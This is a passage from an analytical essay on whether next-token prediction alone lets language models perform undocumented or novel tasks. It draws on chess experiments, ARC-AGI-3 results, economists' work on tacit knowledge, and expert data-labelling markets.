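A second difficulty is that the writers' ability can still limit a model, depending on how it approaches a hard question. The model can predict the outcome, or it can predict what a person reasoning about the question would write. Given a year of emails with a hospital, for example, it could estimate whether the hospital will sign, or it could write out what a shrewd account manager would think on reading the emails and adopt the manager's conclusion. Human ability doesn't limit the first approach, because the prediction is judged against the hospital's actual decision. The second approach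 works because the manager's reasoning is good, and it tends to fail where that reasoning fails. For most office work, imitating reasoning is probably the more useful approach, so the writers' ability remains a limit in practice.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a way past this limit in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great wisdom and ability would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that predicting ordinary people well means understanding the thoughts and circumstances behind their words, and that a model that understands these could extrapolate to someone more capable, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

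A text predictor could plausibly outperform everyone in its data where ability varies in the data and the variation has a clear direction. A model that has read quotes by poor, average and good account managers may well produce one slightly better than the best. This is less plausible where a more capable person would know something that nobody in the data knows, because understanding people better doesn't supply facts they never found out.

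Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) objects to the word "just" in "just a next-token predictor". Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Many neuroscientists also hold that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. In both cases, Alexander argues, the training goal explains how the machinery arose but little about what it does. He cites Anthropic researchers who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents its position in the line as a curve in a six-dimensional space and compares it with the line's length by what amounts to a rotation, which is very different from looking up which word usually follows another.

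Alexander is right that nobody can infer shallow processing from the training goal, and this defeats the version of premise 2 that rests on the goal alone. He also mentions a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction, as an example of a brain operating far outside the conditions that shaped it. This example also raises a problem for defenders of prediction, because a model trained to predict text could likewise do unexpected things on a new kind of task, and some of them will be unhelpful.

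### A chess model that beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a text predictor can outperform the people whose text it learned from. They took a database of about a billion human games from lichess.org, a free chess site, and trained small models to predict the next character in games written as strings of moves. One model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, another on games by players below 1300, and a third on games by players below 1500. The training data included no boards, rules or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of known strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

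The models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the first nearer 1450. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. All three were trained only on prediction, so these results are evidence about prediction alone in the narrow sense.

The gain depended on a sampling setting called the temperature, τ. Software usually applies it by raising each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the model's probabilities stay the same, and a lower τ favours the most likely option. Suppose three players each find the best move half the time, and otherwise each makes a different blunder. A model that predicts them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each blunder 1/6.

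| Temperature | Best move | All three blunders together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 4% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature τ = 1, the model plays exactly as well as the players it was trained on do on average, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in this setting an average can never beat the best individual. At a low temperature, the model plays the move with the most support among those players, which acts as a majority vote and removes any mistake that only a minority makes.

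Sampling at a low temperature doesn't remove mistakes that most players share. If all three players fell for the same trap 60% of the time, a low temperature would make the model fall for it every time. This is probably why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outplay them. The researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found the least variety in that model's training games. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way.

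The improvement was also concentrated in a few positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning from a given position by only about 2 percentage points, but by more than 5 in some positions. Avoiding blunders at critical moments seems to have mattered more than playing slightly better throughout.

The same mechanism should work in an office. A model trained on quotes from a hundred account managers who each make different mistakes could produce quotes with fewer errors than any one of them. The paper also proves that a model sampled at low temperature can beat every expert when each is competent in a different area and guesses elsewhere, so a model could handle leases as well as the firm's best lease specialist and customs rules as well as its best exporter. But if all hundred managers underprice maintenance, the model will too.

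Zhang and colleagues caution that their results show only the removal of errors and give no evidence of solutions a human expert could not devise. In terms of the four grades, the experiment is evidence that prediction can handle new instances and perhaps new combinations. It provides little evidence about new kinds of task, because the game stayed the same throughout.

### Altering a familiar task

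A more direct way to tell skill from memory is to take a task that models do well and change its surface details. Someone who can rearrange blocks can still do it if the blocks have strange names, but a model that relies on remembered examples should get worse.

Early results supported the sceptic's view. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, describes tests with Blocksworld, a planning problem about rearranging coloured blocks. The models did rather badly even on the plain version, and when researchers disguised the wording, the largest models' scores fell to almost zero.

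The disguise was partly to blame. In one version, an object could "feast" another object, which isn't ordinary English. In another, random strings of letters and digits replaced the key words, which most people would find nearly unreadable too. A fair test would have used made-up words in normal grammar. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length in writing before it answers, later did much better on both the plain and the disguised problems. A note now at the top of the post says this improvement should make readers significantly more inclined to think language models are capable of general reasoning.

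Current models also solve everyday problems that older models got wrong. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* asks how many faces each half of a cube has after the cube is cut in two. An old Llama model from Meta answered 3, apparently by halving the 6 in the question. Current models give the right answer, which is 6 if the cut is parallel to a side.

The old failures therefore don't show what language models will never be able to do. They are still some evidence that prediction alone isn't enough, because the model that recovered on Blocksworld had also been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The altered tasks don't settle the dispute over whether that training added the ability or only brought it out.

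### How much data a skill takes

Even if prediction can eventually produce almost any skill, it may need far more data for an unusual task than anyone will ever have. People are much more sample-efficient than text predictors, meaning they improve far more from the same amount of data.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, but that is the upper end of his figures, and at 10 trillion tokens the ratio is 50,000. He also says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of general physical experience.

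One objection to the comparison is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, too little to store anything like a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes. He thinks it more likely that evolution found good learning rules and that people still do the learning in their lifetimes. Another objection is that the count of a person's tokens leaves out sight and touch, which could bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are no less intelligent.

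The most technical objection is that larger models learn more from the same data, so that models the size of a brain might close the gap. Patel tests it with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (weights), D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants. When a developer splits a fixed computing budget between N and D to minimize loss, the term for model size is β/α times the term for data. The published exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which makes this ratio about 0.82. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term 1.82 times as large. It would therefore need less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.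 Patel rounds this to 10, which is still far smaller than 50,000.

The calculation extrapolates the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to, and average loss on all text isn't the same as the ability to learn a job. It is still good evidence that larger models alone won't make today's training methods as sample-efficient as humans.

Patel doubts that this matters for common tasks, because a laboratory can teach a skill once, even very inefficiently, and then use it in billions of sessions. If teaching a model to reconcile accounts cost $50 million and customers used the skill a billion times, the cost would be 5 cents per use. This reasoning doesn't apply to a task that arises twice a year in one firm, which provides too little data for such inefficient training and too little use to recover the cost. This is probably the best argument that unseen tasks are a special problem for prediction.

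In-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, is a partial answer. Patel's totals measure what it takes to train a model from scratch. An employer wants to know how many examples a trained model needs for the next task, and the model may need only three old quotes to pick up a firm's layout. Patel would reply that laboratories still pay hundreds of experts per skill to produce examples, which they would hardly do if a few in the prompt were enough. A test can measure how large the remaining gap is on unfamiliar tasks.

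### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 puzzle games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and is not told the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge from text should be of little direct use. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt.

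Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A player who takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one who takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A player would get the same score by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in about one out of 13 five-level games.

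The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date (2026) | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and condenses long conversations to fit in the context. Press reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,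 not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and the 62.7% that Astra scored on the same harness.

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% must come from what the model could still see of its earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing long records raised Sol's score on the easier public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. These models hold what they learn about a game in their context, so they lose it when that context is removed.

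With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On these games, in-context learning more than closes the gap with humans in sample efficiency, if one counts only experience of the game itself and not the trillions of tokens of earlier training. It is also expensive. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

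The games are also much smaller than a job. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, whereas an account manager spends months learning a territory and keeps what they learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that both the test and real-world tasks involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. But in its report on Astra, ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. The test covers new kinds of task on a small scale, but not new fields, where part of the work is deciding what would count as success.

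These results refute the belief that a system that began as a text predictor can't cope with a new kind of task, but they don't show that prediction alone is enough. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't say how much each contributed. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump to 30.2% either, and The Decoder names targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning as plausible factors. A laboratory could also have trained its model on many similar games, since 25 of the games are public. The foundation warns about this in its paper. After such training, the test games would be new instances of a familiar kind of task.

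A cleaner test would give a base model the same games and the same harness, but no such result seems to have been published. The nearest evidence is in *ARC-AGI-3*, which states that the latest "base LLMs" still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses that term for general-purpose models that answer in one go, without extended reasoning, and such models may have had plenty of post-training. Their failure is evidence against prediction alone, since models with less training would hardly have done better, but they may have failed partly because they had to answer without working the puzzle out first.

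Some of the earlier progress on these puzzles also came from a method close to prediction. The best systems in the foundation's 2024 competition reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles using test-time training, which usually means fine-tuning a model on a puzzle's few examples before it answers. That fine-tuning typically uses the prediction loss, so on the wide reading of "alone", a predictor can make some progress on a new kind of puzzle if someone supplies a few worked examples.

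## Undocumented tasks and what text leaves out

A model can learn a new kind of puzzle from a few worked examples, but nobody has such examples for an undocumented task.

A task can lack a written record for at least four reasons, which sceptics tend to treat as one. More text would remove only some of these obstacles.

### Why there is no record

Some knowledge is written down but private. For example, the medical equipment manufacturer might have a one-page memo that lets account managers take 12% off for hospitals ordering more than ten scanners. The memo is on the company's server, so no model has trained on it. Giving a model that page would supply all the missing information.

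Other knowledge would be easy to write down, but nobody thinks it's worth the trouble. The account manager knows that one hospital's purchasing officer is away until the 14th, and that a demonstration scanner is sitting unused in a warehouse. Either fact would fit in a sentence. But if filing a fact where colleagues can find it takes two minutes, and only one note in fifty helps anybody, each useful note takes 100 minutes of work. More text would solve this problem too, but people would have to keep writing it, because most of these facts are out of date within weeks.

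Some skills are hard to put into words. A good account manager can hear on the phone that a buyer's complaint about the price is just for show. If a trainee asks how she knows, she may say something about tone, which won't help the trainee much. More sales manuals wouldn't help much either, but many recorded calls, together with records of what each buyer did afterwards, might.

Finally, some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. When an account manager doesn't know whether a hospital will accept an 8% price rise, and the hospital's purchasing officer hasn't thought about it yet, text written before the offer can't contain the answer.

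### Polanyi's driver and Hayek's shipper

People often cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi for the idea that important knowledge stays out of books. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a skilled person can use but can't fully state, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a face. Polanyi pointed out that thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar doesn't replace a driver's skill, and that knowing one's own body is different from knowing its physiology.

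In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning of the economy. He wrote that planners and experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. He describes a shipper who makes a living by filling empty or half-filled steamers, and an estate agent who knows about little except temporary opportunities. He argued that knowing about an idle machine can be as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

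Polanyi's driver can't explain the skill of driving, but most of the knowledge Hayek describes could be written down. People keep it private or never bother to record it. Hayek's shipper, for example, could say in one sentence that a steamer is leaving half empty, but has good reason not to, because a competitor might fill it first.

One of Hayek's arguments applies less to a language model than to a central planner. He held that local knowledge can't reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and those details may determine the right decision. A language model can read the individual emails that contain such details, so it doesn't have to rely on the statistics.

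Hayek's point about change applies better to language models. Managers keep goods flowing by making new arrangements every day, in response to circumstances that nobody knew about the day before. A model whose training ended months ago has no information about these circumstances in its weights, so somebody has to supply it in the prompt. Prices already convey some of it. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, and the firms that use tin economise because it costs more, although hardly any of them know why. A model with today's prices in its prompt can also respond to a shortage without knowing its cause.

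### Autor's paradox and Piore's reply

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) uses Polanyi's idea to explain which tasks computers took over. In ordinary programming, a programmer has to understand every step of a task and write it out. Computers therefore took over tasks with explicit rules, such as multiplication and payroll, while people kept those they understand only tacitly, such as developing a hypothesis or organising a closet. Autor cites an estimate that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. Tasks like organising a closet still needed a person despite that fall, so the cost of computing was not what had held back their automation.

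Autor saw two ways around the problem. One is to simplify the machine's surroundings to make up for its limitations (Wladawsky-Berger, 2014). An article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies discusses the Kiva robots in Amazon's warehouses as an example. The other is machine learning, in which a machine infers from human examples the rules that people apply but cannot state. Autor acknowledged progress on both but called the remaining challenges immense.

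Next-token prediction can pick up rules that people follow but can't explain. English speakers say "a small red box" and hardly ever "a red small box". Few of them could state the rule, yet language models follow it because their training text contains millions of examples. Polanyi's paradox was an obstacle for programmers who had to write the rules down, but it is not necessarily one for a predictor, which needs only examples of a skill in use.

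In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, MIT economist Michael Piore reads Autor as saying that only humans can generate and maintain tacit knowledge, so machines will never fully replace them. Piore thinks this may be right but is premature. Statistical learning compares a problem with a vast library of similar problems that people have already solved, and it doesn't require an explanation of why a solution works. Piore conjectures that this makes tacit knowledge easier for machines to acquire than formal knowledge.

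The conjecture depends on having the library, and Piore's observations of factories suggest that the library is often missing. Engineers install a new machine and gradually hand it over to operators with less formal education. The operators come to understand it in their own way, often modify it, and have great trouble explaining what they do. Piore mentions the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where productivity rose by about 2% a year for 15 years, or about 35% in total, without any new capital investment. A company report could show the increase, but probably not what the workers had started doing differently.

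Piore also doubts that such knowledge divides neatly into tasks. He cites building sites in Qatar where workers without a common language kept their balance on poor scaffolding by coordinating their movements. A list of each worker's tasks would leave out this coordination. Tacit knowledge also keeps changing as people work, much as a language does, so even a good record of last year's practice would be partly out of date.

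### Descriptions and performances

Reed makes the fullest case that the missing records matter. In his May 2026 essay, he argues that AI systems that automate AI research could not soon become superintelligent at everything else without leaving the data centre, because getting good at most things takes practice and AI companies lack the data for their models to practise on.

Reed cites the unevenness of AI abilities as evidence that practice matters. He describes models that can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are far from able to practise law, and that lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. Mechanize says one engineer typically spends a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure. Reed thinks this work would be unnecessary if skills carried over easily between tasks.

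He argues that the available text doesn't provide the practice, because for most tasks it consists of descriptions, commentary and advice. Programmers share their code on GitHub, but there is no similar collection of work for closing a round of venture funding or negotiating with the Houthis. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because a learner that needs a thousand times less data still learns nothing about a task if there is no data on it. He suggests imagining how well AI would write code if the internet had never existed, and says that most other tasks are in that position today.

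Code is his main exception, because a model that correctly predicts the next line of a program has written that line. Usually the text only describes the task, as a presidential biography describes governing. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, on commentary about chess instead of on games. His other example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude writes well about Dominion but isn't great at playing it, which Reed attributes to training that favoured advice that looks good over strategies that win.

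Reed then gives two reasons why AI companies could not simulate the missing practice. First, a system that is never used outside the data centre has no way to check whether it is really improving. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, the human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. Second, customers reveal what they want only through what they choose, so the information doesn't exist anywhere before a product reaches them. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. The other players make his strategy useless by about the fifth minute, even though he spends weeks preparing it.

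He concludes that AI companies will have to get this information by deploying their models throughout the economy, and that organisations with private data have more bargaining power than they realise.

The chess experiment in the previous section supports his distinction between describing a task and performing it. The models in that experiment learned to play from game records alone, and they probably would not have learned as much from the same amount of commentary.

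But the board games are weaker evidence about markets. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or commentary, which worked because the rules determine who has won. Dominion has complete rules too, so a model could play copies of itself millions of times. A model that plays Dominion badly lacks practice that a laboratory could easily provide. Twilight Imperium is the better comparison, since Reed's plans fail because of what other people decide to do.

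The exception for code also seems too generous in one way and too narrow in another. Finished programs leave out the drafting and revising, as *Process vs. Product* points out. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that code is an imperfect record, and thinks this is why firms can't yet simply hire coding agents as engineers. But his criterion covers much more than code, since people also produce contracts, translations, tender documents and replies to customer complaints as text. An old sales quote is the product itself, even if nobody recorded the phone calls that led to it.

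One reader of the essay objects that the ability to handle new cases may appear suddenly. In small experiments, a network sometimes suddenly starts getting new cases right long after memorising its training data, which researchers call grokking. If the same happened with jobs, practice in a few industries with plenty of data could carry over to the rest. This is possible, but the reader gives no evidence that it happens with anything close to a whole job.

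### What a text reveals without stating it

Reed's distinction also leaves out how much a text can reveal that its writer never stated. For example, in a year of emails with a hospital, the account manager never writes that the buyer's complaint about the price was for show. But she refuses to lower the price, and the order arrives two days later. A model predicts both messages better if it has learned to tell a complaint like this from a serious one. As with the doctors' notes in the previous section, predicting the text can require knowledge that the writer didn't put into words.

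*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses a standard statistical model of a document, in which a hidden context comes first and determines the probabilities of the words that follow. Only the words appear in the text, so a good predictor has to infer the context from them.

Some evidence suggests that trained models infer hidden context from text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the representations a model learns from next-token prediction approximate the logarithms of the probabilities of hidden concepts, given the text. In the emails, one such concept could be whether the buyer is in a hurry. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang et al. looked for hidden context in actual models using probes, which are simple programs used to estimate a property from a model's internal state. The probes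 recovered information about the process that had generated a text and, in large language models, the mix of topics in a document.

A document's topics are much easier to detect than a bluff, and the proof covers only concepts that affect the words. Neither paper shows that a model can do what the account manager does. But together they are good evidence that a text predictor can learn more than its texts explicitly state.

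### When the text can't separate two cases

Working backwards from the words fails when two different situations produce the same words. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, gives a mathematical account of this limit, as a companion to an earlier paper of his. He separates three probability distributions that people often confuse:

- the distribution of the next token given both the text so far and the circumstances, such as facts, goals and intentions
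- the distribution given the text alone
- the distribution that a particular model has learned.

The text-only distribution is an average over all the circumstances z that could lie behind the text, each weighted by how probable the text makes it:

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | text, z) · P(z | text), summed over z.

The statistical term for this averaging is marginalization. A model trained perfectly on unlimited text would learn the distribution of the next token given the text alone, but it could not recover the distribution that also takes the circumstances into account. The two distributions match only if the circumstances add no information about the next token beyond what the text provides. Corielli calls the missing information a sufficiency gap and measures it in bits.

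His example compares a string of 0s and 1s that strictly alternates with one in which each digit is a fair coin toss. Coin tosses can alternate by chance, and then the text doesn't show which process produced it.

The same arithmetic applies to the account manager's buyers. Suppose 100 buyers write the same emails. Sixty have decided to sign and will, while the other 40 are undecided and sign half the time, so 60 + 20 = 80 will sign. A perfect text predictor gives each buyer an 80% chance of signing.

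That figure is correct on average but wrong for every buyer, because the true chance is 100% for those who have decided and 50% for the others. The predictor's average loss is about 0.72 bits per buyer. Someone who knew which buyers had decided would have a loss of 0 bits on each of those 60 and 1 bit on each of the other 40, or 0.4 on average. Neither more emails of the same kind nor a larger model can remove the 0.32-bit difference.

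Changing the sampling temperature doesn't help. In the chess experiment, a low temperature removed blunders that only a minority of players made. Here, a low temperature would make the model predict that every buyer is certain to sign, including the undecided ones. Raising the temperature to 2 would reduce the 80% to 67%, which is closer to the truth for undecided buyers but further from it for the rest.

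Information from outside the emails helps. Suppose a colleague has met one of the undecided buyers and correctly reports that the buyer is undecided. How far the prediction should move depends on how often such reports are right.

| How often the colleague is right | Chance that the buyer has already decided | Predicted chance of signing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 60% | 80% |
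| 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 14% | 57% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

Based on the emails alone, the probability of "already decided" is 60%, so the colleague's report outweighs them only if the colleague is right more than 60% of the time. Corielli proves that this threshold holds in general. Even a report that is right 90% of the time closes only part of the gap. The model must also have learned what the report means. It will interpret "she hasn't made up her mind" correctly, but perhaps not a status code that only this firm uses.

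The example also shows how text can carry traces of an unstated skill. Suppose that undecided buyers are three times as likely to reply late. A late reply then has the same effect as a report from a colleague who is right 75% of the time, and lowers the prediction to 67%. A model could learn this pattern from many email threads even if no account manager has noticed it. A predictor can learn unstated knowledge to the extent that the knowledge leaves differences like this in the text.

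Corielli presents the result as a clarification, not a newly discovered failing, which seems right. It applies to anyone, human or model, who has only the emails. The account manager does better because she can phone the buyer. The result doesn't depend on how a model was trained, so it gives no special reason to doubt next-token prediction. It also doesn't establish how large the gaps are in real work.

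Public text is also an unreliable source for the 60% figure. A model trained on the web learns how negotiations go from the ones people chose to publish, and salespeople probably write up their successes more often than their failures. More text of this kind would make the model more confident in its estimates, but they would describe a different population of buyers from the manufacturer's.

### Where a model trained on public text fails

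If "alone" means a base model trained on public text, with nothing in the prompt except the request, premise 2 is largely right about undocumented tasks. The model can't apply a discount rule it has never seen or know that a scanner is standing unused in the warehouse. But a new employee couldn't do these things on their first day either. The model fails because it lacks information, and it may do the task well once somebody gives it the rule or mentions the scanner. For facts that nobody writes down, the obstacle is the work of recording them and keeping them current, which a firm can choose to do.

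Other information is missing from documents because it doesn't exist yet, such as a customer's answer to a future offer. Account managers don't have it either, and firms routinely make decisions without it. Suppose the model estimates that a hospital has an 80% chance of accepting a price of $100,000 and a 70% chance of accepting $108,000. Ignoring costs, that estimate is enough to choose the lower price, because its expected revenue is $80,000, compared with $75,600 for the higher one. Reed is right that nobody can simulate a particular customer's answer, but he understates how useful a forecast can be when there are many similar customers.

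The forecast is of little use for the new type of contract, which has no precedents. Somebody has to make the offer and see what happens. The reply is text, so a base model can then read it in its next prompt. The need to test the offer supports Reed's conclusion about a system shut inside a data centre, but it is less of a problem for a predictor that works with customers every day.

Skill that is hard to put into words is the one case that depends on what prediction can learn, and the answer varies with how people use the skill. A predictor can probably learn much of the judgment of people who negotiate by email or draft contracts, because their text shows traces of it, but the ironworkers at Horndal left almost no written trace of theirs. Hearing a bluff on the phone falls in between, because a transcript keeps the buyer's words but usually loses the hesitation before them.

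## Recording work so that it can be predicted

The manufacturer could keep the audio of its account managers' calls, not just the transcripts, along with each buyer's eventual decision. It could then train a model on both with the same prediction loss, which the wider reading of "alone" allows. Recording work in this way is the main reply to the claim that prediction fails at undocumented tasks.

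AI companies already pay experts to produce such records, and internet platforms train models on their own logs of user behaviour. Some researchers also hope that models will learn from doing work for customers.

### Buying demonstrations

AI laboratories long relied on text from the web and on low-paid workers who did simple labelling, such as drawing boxes around motorcycles in photographs. According to a Rutgers University article about a study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol, that era is largely over. The laboratories now buy complex demonstrations of white-collar work, particularly in science, law, medicine and academic research. If a lawyer drafts a clause for an unusual lease and keeps every revision, the laboratory gets a record of the work that it can train a model on with the ordinary prediction loss.

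The firms that recruit these experts have grown very quickly. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and its rival Scale AI $870 million, according to *Feeding the machine*. Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruitment business, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. That is about 70% more than in all of 2025, according to the data firm Sacra, which also estimates that Mercor's customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026.

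Most of this money comes from a few buyers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large general-purpose models, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers. The experts receive 60–70% of what customers pay, or more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

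These totals overstate the demand for demonstrations. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade answers written by models. A grade is useful for training by reward, but it isn't a record of someone doing the task. Many of the same vendors also sell practice environments for AI agents. Laboratories pay heavily for expertise, but none of the revenue figures separates these products, so we can't tell from them how much of that expertise is used for prediction.

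An expert who works by the hour for a data firm can also reproduce only part of a job. A retired account manager could write quotes for imaginary hospitals, but couldn't record how a real hospital would reply. Mercor's chief executive seems to agree that this is a limit. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the clearest picture of economically valuable work is inside companies, and his firm now sells its services to companies as well as to laboratories.

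### Predicting what a user does next

Some records cost almost nothing to make. Whenever someone skips a video or shares it, the platform can log the action. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, trained a recommendation model at Meta on logs of this kind. They wrote each user's history as a sequence in which items and actions alternate:

Φ_0, a_0, Φ_1, a_1, …, Φ_n, a_n

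Here Φ is a piece of content, such as a video, and a is what the user did with it. To rank the videos it might show next, the system places each candidate at the end of the sequence and estimates the probability of each possible action:

P(a_{n+1} | Φ_0, a_0, …, Φ_n, a_n, Φ_{n+1})

This is next-token prediction with actions as tokens, except that in ranking the loss applies only to the actions, not to the items. The platform can then favour the candidates with the most promising predicted actions.

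In live tests, the new ranking model raised the main measure of engagement by 12.4% and the main measure of consumption by 4.4%. Its competitor was a strong one, since hundreds of people had worked on the existing system over several years. The model also kept improving as Zhai and colleagues increased the computation used to train it. In the stage that selects candidates, they fitted the share of cases in which the right item appeared among the model's top 100 with

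hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 ln C,

where C is the amount of training computation. Each tenfold increase in C therefore adds about 4.5 percentage points. The trend held over a thousandfold range.

A version of the model that used only the content of the videos, without the logs of users' actions, had a hit rate of 11.6%, compared with 36.9% for the best version trained on those actions. This supports Reed's distinction between describing an activity and recording it, because information about the videos was a poor substitute for a record of what people did with them.

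Other companies have since deployed similar systems. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports up to 4.2% more advertising revenue at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, where the system serves over 400 million users. Its successor added another 3.07%, according to *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026). *LIGE-GR* (2026) reports gains of 0.11% and 0.07% in the number of sessions on Instagram Reels and Facebook Video. The measures differ, and each system was compared with a different existing system, so these figures don't show whether the method's benefits are diminishing.

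Prediction from the right records can clearly earn a lot of money. But systems that choose the next video for 400 million people are weak evidence about paid work, because that was never anyone's job. They also predict the customer's behaviour rather than the worker's. A person or a program still has to turn the prediction into a decision, which is harder than it looks.

Suppose the manufacturer trains a model on its sales log and makes whichever offer has the highest predicted chance of success. In the past, its managers offered discounts only to buyers who sounded doubtful. Of a hundred doubtful buyers offered a discount, 50 signed, and of a hundred keen buyers offered full price, 90 signed. If the log leaves out how the buyers sounded, the model will correctly predict 50% with a discount and 90% without one, and the firm will stop giving discounts. If only 30 of the hundred doubtful buyers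 would have signed at full price, the firm will lose 20 sales for every hundred such buyers.

A large platform can catch such mistakes with an experiment. In the Instagram test, the new system and the old one each served 1.5% of users, still a very large number of people. A firm that sells scanners to forty hospitals can't do this, so it depends much more on what its log contains.

### Skill recovered from conversations

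Customer support is closer to ordinary paid work. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, each labeled with its outcome and whether the agent was a top performer.

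Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. We would expect this if the assistant had learned some of the best agents' habits and passed them on to the others. The study doesn't test prediction alone, because the developer used labels to identify which conversations were worth copying, and a human agent, not the model, dealt with the customer.

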